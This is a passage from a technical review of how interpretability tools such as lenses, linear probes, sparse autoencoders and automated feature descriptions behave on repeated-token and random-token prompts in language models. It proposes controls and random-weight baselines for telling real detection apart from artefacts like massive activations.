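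The two middle columns differ partly because the researchers sorted the features by what happened when they strengthened them. The last column is better evidence because the researchers didn't use the effects of weakening the features to select them. But on academic and everyday questions, where answers were less repetitive to begin with, switching the features off changed the scores by at most 0.03. Ordinary top-k sampling, which draws each word at random from the few most likely, also lowered GPT-2's score on the list questions to 0.13, the same score that Yao and colleagues report for their method.

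Few of the labels relate to repetition. The features found in more than one question set mostly have labels about names, dates and mathematics, such as "proper names of individuals or entities". Strongly amplifying a name feature may make the model write a name repeatedly, in which case the label is correct and "repetition feature" describes a side effect of the amplification.

The study doesn't show whether these features fire on a long run of one token. Yao and colleagues built 4,500 texts that repeat a token or a short group of tokens, but used them only to choose the repeat score. Running those texts through the dictionaries would test this directly.

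### Lenses

A lens turns a middle layer's vector into a prediction about tokens. The *logit lens* treats the vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ as if it were the model's last, and applies the final normalisation and the output matrix $W_U$:

$$p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The *logit lens* has no fitted parameters. The *tuned lens* first replaces $h_\ell$ with $A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell$. Researchers train $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ on ordinary text so that the result matches the model's final prediction.

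Sun and colleagues showed that normalisation makes tokens with massive activations nearly identical. With the spikes of 2,000 and 1,000 from the earlier example, anything specific to the repeated word has less than 1/150 of the effect on the lens's output that it would have in an ordinary vector. The logit lens should therefore give almost the same tokens for "cat", "the" and a lone BOS token, until the late blocks cancel the spikes. If the output stage gives the spike channels very little weight, the lens should return a nearly flat distribution instead.

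The tuned lens could do better than the logit lens, because its map acts before normalisation and can remove the spike channels. But training does little to encourage this if only one position in a 2,000-token text has spikes. On random tokens, both lenses should receive vectors of ordinary size after the first position, even if there is no sensible next token to decode.

These are all predictions, and they seem not to have been tested directly on long runs. Yao and colleagues used a related method to choose their layers. For eight short prompts with recurring words, they measured how much each layer's residual stream favoured a repeated word over an alternative, and found the largest contributions in the middle and final layers. These prompts mix different words, so there is no reason to expect a first-token state. The filler dots in DeepSeek V3 show that identical tokens can decode to task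 content.

### Probes and mean differences

A linear probe computes $w\cdot x+b$, with $w$ and $b$ fitted to labelled examples. A mean-difference direction is the average activation for one class minus the average for another.

On ordinary text, massive activations hardly reduced the accuracy of trained probes. Delisle and Tan fitted probes for sentiment, news topic and emotion in eight models, using the average activation over up to 64 tokens. Removing the leading direction from the activations changed average accuracy by at most 0.17 percentage points. Probes using only that direction reached 38% to 40% accuracy, not far above guessing. The models depend on the direction much more than the probes do. Replacing each token's value along it with the average raised Qwen2.5 7B's prediction loss from 2.58 to 8.44.

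Probes that use a single direction are more vulnerable. In Llama 3.1 8B, Delisle and Tan tried to predict the surprisal of the next token from the activation along one randomly chosen direction. The better of 32 such directions explained about 32% of the variation. This fell to 0.8% when the directions had to be at right angles to the leading direction, which massive activations dominate. The random directions had worked only because each contained a little of that leading direction.

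Mean-difference directions can fail in the same way. Suppose the first token of each text has a value of 2,000 in a spike channel and the other tokens have values near zero. The channel then averages about 100 over a 20-token text and about 80 over a 25-token text. If the texts in one class are 20 tokens long and those in the other are 25, the class averages differ by about 20 in that channel, compared with perhaps 0.2 in other channels, so the direction would mostly measure length. A run of repeated tokens in which every copy has the value 2,000 would average 2,000, far outside the range of the examples, and would get an extreme score for reasons unrelated to the classes.

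A probe fitted only on later tokens has a different weakness. The spike channel is close to zero in all of the probe's training examples, so a stray weight of 0.001 on that channel barely affects the score. When the channel's value is 2,000, the same weight adds 2 to the score, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 88%. The probe should therefore give much the same, often confident, answer for every repeated word in a long run. This prediction would be easy to check, but there seems to be no published test.

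### A prediction built from average attention

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, provide a worked example of how averaging can fail, and a direct test on random tokens. For each attention head, they measured the average attention $P_{st}$ that occurrences of vocabulary item $s$ give to item $t$. If $c_t$ is the average vector of item $t$ and $v(c_t)$ the value computed from it, the predicted output of the head is

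$$\hat z_s=\sum_t P_{st}\,v(c_t)$$

Repeating this layer by layer predicts how each item's average vector changes through the model. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and true vectors was 0.91 in GPT-2, 0.83 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.82 in Qwen3 14B, but clearly lower in two Llama models.

Adler and colleagues ruled out the attention step as the cause of the error. When they started each layer from the true averages, the predicted attention output was as accurate for the Llama models as for the others. Almost all the error in Llama 3.2 3B arose in the feed-forward block of layer 1, where the method applies the block once to an average vector instead of averaging the block's outputs. They add that outlier channels seem to contribute.

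Layer 1, counting from zero, is also where a closely related model produces its massive activations. When Delisle and Tan removed the leading direction from that layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B, prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 10.91.

Because the amplifying block has a quadratic form, an average of token vectors could trigger a spike that none of the real tokens has. Suppose each of 100 vectors has a component of 1 along the sensitive direction and a component of 10 along a perpendicular direction of its own. Each vector's squared cosine with the sensitive direction is about 0.01. Averaging leaves the shared component at 1 but shrinks the perpendicular part to 1, so the squared cosine rises to 0.5 and the block's output grows about 50-fold.

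In their test on random tokens, Adler and colleagues predicted each attention head's output on each prompt from the head's average behaviour. They measured the deviation from this prediction as one minus the cosine similarity, and split it into a part due to unusual attention and a part due to unusual value vectors. Each random prompt contained at most 12 random tokens.

| Model and prompt | Total deviation | From attention | From values |
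|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, natural text | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2, random tokens | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B, natural text | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B, random tokens | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

In GPT-2, the two can be distinguished by how the total divides between attention and value vectors, but not by the total itself. Random tokens form unusual pairs, which changes attention, while their value vectors stay close to average because the context adds little information to them.

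Adler and colleagues also say that replacing attention with its predicted average does no harm on random prompts. That fits GPT-2, whose loss fell by 0.82, but Gemma 2 2B's loss rose by 2.00, almost as much as the 2.36 rise on natural text.

A repeated-token run with nothing before it should have the opposite split. It contains only one vocabulary item, so the predicted and actual attention both give that item a total weight of 1. Attention therefore contributes exactly zero to any deviation, which must come entirely from the values.

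As one baseline, the study also ran each vocabulary item after only a BOS token, which is close to testing an empty context. The average cosine similarity between the resulting vector and the item's average vector in real text was 0.80 in GPT-2, 0.69 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.52 in Qwen3 14B.

### Descriptions in words

Delisle and Tan had one language model write a one-sentence description of each dictionary feature, and a second model use the description to predict where the feature fires. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The 100 features in GPT-2 whose removal raised the prediction loss most scored 0.47, compared with 0.75 for 100 random features. When the two models swapped roles, those 100 features scored 0.67, so their low score was partly due to which model wrote the descriptions and which made the predictions.

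Removing the leading direction before training the dictionary raised the scores of the top features to 0.73 and 0.72, but in Llama 3.1 8B it lowered them from about 0.83 to 0.74. This may be because features that fire almost only at the BOS token are easy to describe.

Newer methods train a language model to describe an activation vector in words. The describing model writes a fluent sentence for any vector, even that of a lone BOS token. If its training included first tokens, it might correctly describe the beginning of a document; otherwise, the sentence could be about almost anything. Given middle-layer activations from a Llama-style model, it should also write nearly the same description for a long run of "cat" as for a long run of "the". This prediction also has no published test. A researcher who tried only one word could easily mistake the description for something the Llama-style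 model had computed about that word.

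## What it shows when a method flags these prompts or misses them

If a method gives nearly the same description for a long run of "cat" and a long run of "the", the description may be right, or the method may have failed in the same way on both prompts. To tell which, a researcher has to work out beforehand what the method should report and whether these prompts are worth flagging at all.

### The case for flagging them

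Repeated-token runs in Llama-style models most clearly meet the definition of a distinct regime. Nearly any repeated word produces the same internal state, which differs from that of later tokens in ordinary text. Researchers can also switch off its cause by removing one or two sink neurons, which shortens the repeated tokens' vectors. The change is very large, so if a method that claims to describe what a model is computing misses it, the method's failure to flag subtler changes is little evidence that they are absent.

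Nobody seems to have defended this as a general rule for interpretability methods, but some studies imply it. Skean and colleagues gave Pythia 410M what they call extreme prompts to learn how its layers respond, which makes sense only if the response is informative. Yona and colleagues present failures on repeated tokens as something interpretability can diagnose and repair.

A correct flag applies to a position rather than a whole prompt, because every ordinary text also begins with a token in the first-token state. A long run of a repeated token is unusual because hundreds of its positions are in that state at once.

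The case is much weaker for random tokens. They lack grammar and topic, but no neuron or layer is known to produce a distinct "random" state, and the vectors differ from one random prompt to the next.

### The case for treating them as noise

Some methods have a narrower purpose, such as telling whether a model is recalling a fact or reasoning. A repeated-word prompt requires neither, so if the method returns "recall" with 90% confidence, the mistake was applying it to that prompt. Excluding such prompts avoids this mistake and keeps a few extreme values from dominating averages.

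This position, too, is mostly implicit in what researchers do. Many feature dictionaries leave out start tokens or tokens with extreme norms. *Representation Dynamics Reveal Semantic Saliency and Similarity for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) does something similar in models that process images. It identifies one channel in which a few image tokens have extreme values, then excludes every token whose absolute value there exceeds 50. The paper aims to reduce the number of image tokens and takes no position on degenerate prompts. Su and colleagues come closest to stating the view in their survey of attention sinks, where they describe sink tokens as uninformative in both language and vision models. In vision models, the sinks are often patches of background.

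A token can carry little meaning and still be essential, as Llama 2 7B's failure without its massive activations showed. A rule that excludes every token with an extreme value in a spike channel might remove one token from an ordinary text, but in Llama 2 7B it removes every copy in a run of repeated tokens that has nothing before it. The analysis then returns no result, when it should have warned the researcher.

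The two positions conflict less once it is clear what the method is meant to cover. A dictionary meant to cover a model's activations in general should represent the first-token state. A recall probe doesn't need a label for that state, but it should return no answer and record why. Neither kind of method should silently discard the input or confidently assign it a label from a list that doesn't apply.

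### What a sound method should report

For a repeated-token run, the natural comparison is the same token standing alone. Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the vector of a lone token $x$ after layer $\ell$, and $h_\ell(p,x^n)$ the vector of the last of $n$ copies after a prefix $p$. The relative gap between them is

$$D_\ell(n)=\frac{\|h_\ell(p,x^n)-h_\ell(x)\|}{\|h_\ell(x)\|}$$

In a conventional model with rotary positions, this gap shrinks to zero at every layer as the run gets longer, by the convergence theorem. With no prefix, the gap is zero for every $n$, apart from rounding.

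The case without a prefix is a weaker test than it looks, because every copy of the token has the same vector. Any method that reads one vector at a time and always gives the same output for the same vector must therefore give the same output at every copy. Even a dictionary with random weights would pass. A failure suggests a software error or a method that uses something besides the vector, such as the token's position. A run after a prefix is a harder test, because the vectors only approach each other and the method has to treat similar vectors similarly.

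Random-token prompts also allow an exact check. If a random-token prompt and a news article begin with the same token, their vectors at the first position are identical, so a sound method should give both the same reading there. At later positions the method may report differences, but those differences should concern what random text lacks, such as grammar and topic.

The layers matter as well. In Llama 2 7B, the extreme values appear in the feed-forward block of layer 2 and disappear in the feed-forward block of layer 31. For a run long enough to have converged, the expected pattern is:

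| Part of the model | A run of "cat" against "cat" alone | A run of "cat" against a run of "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 2's feed-forward block | Nearly the same | Different |
| From there to layer 31's feed-forward block | Nearly the same | Nearly the same after normalisation |
| After layer 31's feed-forward block | Nearly the same | Can differ again |

A method that detects massive activations should therefore start flagging these prompts at layer 2. If it flags them earlier, it is using something else, perhaps the word itself or the mark that Llama 2's first attention layer puts on first tokens.

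Because these predictions differ, a single "degenerate" label doesn't work for all these prompts. Skean and colleagues found that repetition lowers entropy and random tokens raise it, while an empty context has the ordinary state of a first token. If repeated runs shifted some score by -2 relative to ordinary text and random prompts shifted it by +2, averaging the two shifts would give zero. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that degenerate prompts have no effect, even though both groups differ clearly from ordinary text.

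### Four results and what could produce them

A method can separate these prompts from ordinary text, fail to separate them, give scattered readings, or match a repeated run with the first-token state. Each result may or may not be evidence that the method works, depending on what caused it.

| Result | Explanations that credit the method | Explanations that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from ordinary text | It detects the first-token state at many positions, or missing grammar in random text | It reads vector length, prompt length, the repeated word or a missing BOS token |
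| No separation | It measures something that the input really doesn't change | Its training excluded the relevant positions, or the run was too short |
| Scattered readings | The inputs really differ, as random prompts do | Small changes push features over a cutoff, or the vectors lie far outside the training range |
| Match with the first-token state | It represents the convergence correctly | Both vectors are merely long, or both fall outside its range and get the same default answer |

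Separating these prompts from ordinary text is the easiest result to obtain and to overrate. If the runs have 500 tokens and the ordinary texts have 64, a method that uses only prompt length will separate them perfectly. A method that only measures how often "the" appears will also separate runs of "the" from articles. Comparing runs with texts of equal length rules out prompt length as the explanation, and testing on runs of words that weren't used to fit the method makes detection of a particular word a less likely one.

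When a method finds no difference, the result may be correct. For example, the first position of a random prompt contains nothing unusual. But a long repeated run in Llama 2 does produce unusual vectors, so if a method misses them, a researcher should check whether it received them intact. Rescaling hides differences in vector length, and an exclusion rule can remove the repeated tokens' vectors before the method runs.

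Scatter can come from the method itself. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied dictionaries that keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features for each vector. They reworded texts without changing the meaning and checked which features stayed active. In one GPT-2 dictionary, features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it. When they raised $k$ from 32 to 128, the share of rare features that survived rewording fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though the dictionaries reconstructed the vectors more accurately.

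Huang and colleagues did not test degenerate prompts, but the same cutoff would apply. When a run follows a prefix, its vector changes slightly with each copy, so a feature near the cutoff could switch on and off even though the model's state is changing smoothly. Recording each feature's distance from the cutoff would reveal this. Without a prefix, the copies have identical vectors, so no feature can switch on or off between them.

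A match with the first-token state is hard to avoid in the middle layers, because the normalised vectors there are nearly identical, as Sun and colleagues found. The match is therefore less impressive than it looks. A method that uses those vectors will match a run of "cat" with almost any first token. A dictionary trained without first tokens would also match them, because it would reconstruct both badly. The early layers are more informative, because a converged run of "cat" should match a lone "cat" there but not a lone "the".

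### Weighing two results together

One successful test is often weaker evidence than it seems, because several explanations predict the same result. An example with invented probabilities shows how much evidence a second test can add.

Suppose we start with three equally likely hypotheses about a method: it responds to structure, meaning the match between a copy and the lone token; it responds only to vector size; or it responds to nothing relevant and flags inputs more or less by chance. The researcher first checks whether the method flags a long run of a repeated token, then removes the spike channels from every vector, rescales all vectors to the same length and checks again.

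| Hypothesis | Chance of a flag | Chance of a flag after removal and rescaling | Product | Probability if both tests give a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads structure | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.760 | 88% |
| Reads only size | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 11% |
| Reads nothing relevant | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 1% |

The last column divides each product by their sum, 0.865. The initial probabilities cancel because they are equal.

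The first flag alone would leave only a 5% probability that the method reads nothing relevant, with 47.5% each for structure and size. It can't distinguish structure from size because the flag was equally likely under both. Nearly all the evidence for telling them apart comes from the second test. If the flag had disappeared after removal and rescaling, the probabilities would have been about 17% for structure, 75% for size and 8% for a method that reads nothing relevant.

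The 88% holds only if the list of hypotheses is complete. A method that only recognises the repeated word would probably also pass both tests, because removing two channels out of 4,096 leaves most information about the word in place. If we add that explanation to the list with the same initial probability and the same predictions as structure, each ends up at about 47%. Repeating these two tests would not separate them, however many times it was done.

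### Controls that separate the explanations

The researcher therefore needs tests on which structure, size and word identity make different predictions. In a Llama-style model, four controls do this.

| Control | Method reads structure | Method reads only size | Method reads only the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| More copies after a fixed prefix | Reading approaches that of the lone token | Reading approaches that of the lone token | Little change |
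| One different token at the start of a run | Match mostly lost at later copies | Flag mostly lost at later copies | Flag remains |
| Sink neurons set to zero | Match remains | Flag lost | Flag remains |
| Model without massive activations | Match remains | Flag lost | Flag remains |

The repeat counts need to extend to several thousand, because in some models a sink forms only after that many copies. A study that stopped at 100 could conclude that a method misses the state when the model had not yet entered it. Running the same counts without a prefix checks for effects of length. The last copy's vector is then the same at every count, so any change in the reading must come from the length of the input or the position.

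In the Llama models, inserting one different token near the start of a repeated-token run keeps most of the later copies from developing massive activations. The insertion barely changes the run's length or vocabulary, so if a method's reading changes a lot, little else in the input can explain it. This control works poorly in Pythia, where a different token hardly restores the normal attention sink.

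Sink-neuron ablation is hard to interpret unless the researcher also runs the lone token through the edited model. Setting a neuron to zero amounts to changing a few weights, and the convergence theorem holds for any weights. In the edited model, the last copy should therefore still approach the lone token, although neither has an extreme norm anymore. Comparing copies from the edited model with a lone token from the original model would produce a difference that has nothing to do with the method.

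A model without massive activations gives the same separation without editing the model. A gated model works, but a model with learned sink numbers doesn't, because the copies of a repeated token may settle into a state that the token never has when it appears alone.

No single control rules out every alternative explanation. The repeat series and the inserted token test whether the method responds only to the word, while ablation and the model without outliers test whether it responds only to activation size. Passing all four would be considerable evidence that the method detects this state, but not that it detects others.

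### Random baselines and earlier sanity checks

A degenerate prompt removes content from the input but leaves the model intact. Researchers can also do the reverse by giving ordinary text to a model or tool with random weights. If a method still returns convincing explanations, those explanations can't be evidence of anything the model learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. The paper reproduces the effect in a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. A simple probe still predicted whether sentences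 from film reviews were positive or negative more accurately than one would expect from a network that had learned nothing.

The idea is older. As that paper recounts, Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an input that drive a model's output, can look plausible even after the model's weights are randomized. Hewitt and Liang warned in 2019 that a probe's accuracy can reflect the power of the probe more than the quality of the model's representation, because a probe flexible enough to learn arbitrary labels for words will also do well on meaningful ones.

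For repeated tokens, testing a method on a model with random weights separates what the architecture guarantees from what training adds. The proof that the copies' vectors stay identical in a run without a prefix does not depend on the weights' values, so it also holds for an untrained model with rotary positions. A method that distinguishes these runs from ordinary text by their identical vectors should therefore work on that model too. Massive activations depend on a few neurons with unusual trained weights, so a method meant to detect them should no longer flag these prompts in the random model.

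Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this kind of baseline to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then scored the description by how well it helped identify the tokens where the feature fired. In the larger models, features from the random networks often scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a token was given a new random vector.

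The explanation is probably that a random network still preserves information about which token it received. A feature that fires only on "the" is easy to describe, whether or not the model has learned anything. Heap and colleagues found support for this by measuring how many different tokens each feature responded to. The number grew with depth in trained models, whereas features in random models usually continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. A dictionary with a good interpretability score could therefore flag a run of "the" through a single-token feature but have no feature that represents the first-token state.

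Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained but restricted what the dictionary could learn. They fixed the feature directions at random values, fixed the encoder weights that determine when each feature fires, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. In their main comparison, which they ran only once, the restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability and fully trained ones scored 0.90, where guessing would score 0.5. The table shows other scores for one type of dictionary in Gemma 2 2B.

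| Dictionary | Variance explained | Accuracy of a probe on one feature | Success at targeted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

These results are less negative for sparse autoencoders than the headline suggests. No restricted dictionary matches the trained one on every measure, and the best probing and editing scores come from different rows. Across models and layers, fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 reconstruction comparisons, 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

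The dictionary with directions "near a random start" is also less random than its name implies. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. A unit vector at that limit still has a component of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ at right angles to the start, and training can turn this component in any perpendicular direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 lets a direction match a feature much more closely than chance would. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start has almost no chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given true feature, but this doesn't rule out a useful partial match.

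Their test on artificial data is more damaging, because the true features were known. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. So good reconstruction of a run of repeated tokens would not show that the dictionary has found the directions the model uses.

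### Why success does not carry over to recall and reasoning

A method that passes every control on repeated tokens may still not be ready for harder questions, such as whether a model is recalling or reasoning. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* shows how different that problem is. Its abstract mentions three model families, but the experiments it describes used only Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

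Its intervention results look selective:

| Components switched off | Change in recall accuracy | Change in reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with recall | -15% | -2% |
| Associated with reasoning | -3% | -14% |
| Random, in equal number | -2% | -2% |

This pattern is the study's best evidence, since confounded measurements alone wouldn't produce it so easily. But if the scores are percentage points, a drop of 15 is only four or five of the 30 questions of each type. Each question is then worth 3.3 points, so a change of 2 can't come from a single run with right-or-wrong scoring. The figures must involve some averaging or another scoring rule.

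The results by layer are less clear. The paper concludes that early and middle layers mainly support recall and deeper layers support reasoning, but its cross-validation assigned layers 1, 2 and 18 to reasoning and layers including 17, 19 and 25 to recall.

Some of the differences between recall and reasoning may come from the questions themselves. One recall question asks for the capital of France. Its reasoning counterpart states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. It has 17 words instead of six, and a model could answer it from memory without using either premise. Other reasoning questions are translation puzzles in languages such as Chickasaw, which look nothing like a question about capitals. About 74% of attention heads and a third of feed-forward neurons differed between the two types of question, and differences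 that widespread could easily be due in part to length, vocabulary and layout.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) raises the same problem for reasoning tests in general, because a model can answer many of them using memorised text or familiar word patterns. The label "reasoning" then describes what the test's designer intended, which may not be what the model did. For a run of one repeated token, the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's intention, because the researcher can run the model on that token alone and compare the vectors.

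*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows how a probe's perfect accuracy can mislead. The researchers gave Qwen3 14B 750 questions from three datasets, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But because each type had its own dataset, the probe could have been identifying the dataset instead. When the researchers removed everything in the activation vectors that could be linearly predicted from the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance.

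The procedure itself largely caused that fall, because removing what the dataset label predicts gives all three groups nearly the same average vector. When the averages are exactly equal, the best logistic probe gives the vector no weight, so it would score at chance even if the model had three separate modes of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the step may remove real signal. Their data show that the 100% accuracy was no evidence for the modes, but not that the modes are absent.

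They also tried to steer the model by adding the difference between two groups' average vectors. This corrected 40.0% of previously wrong answers, compared with 31.7% on average for 20 random directions of the same size. The reported p-value of 0.286 corresponds to five of the 20 random directions doing at least as well. The test used at most 15 questions, too few to rule out a modest effect.

Flagging a repeated run doesn't show that a method can handle confounds like these. A detector can flag the run from two spike channels whose values are thousands of times the usual size. The final token of a normal question has no values that large, and the channels that identify a repeated run may carry almost no information about recall or reasoning. Failing on a repeated run also doesn't show that a method will fail on normal questions. A dictionary trained without first tokens may represent every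 copy of "the" in a repeated run poorly and still represent later tokens in a question well.

A fairer test of recall and reasoning would keep the useful feature of repeated-token prompts, a known answer. Researchers could use invented places, so that the model can't know the continent from memory and has to combine the premises. A matching recall question could contain the same words in nearly the same order but state the continent outright, so that the model only has to retrieve it from the prompt. A third version, with real places that the model is known to recognise, would test recall of facts from training. If a method still separated the versions after researchers had matched their length, vocabulary and layout, that would be evidence that it distinguishes recall from reasoning, which results on repeated tokens can't provide.
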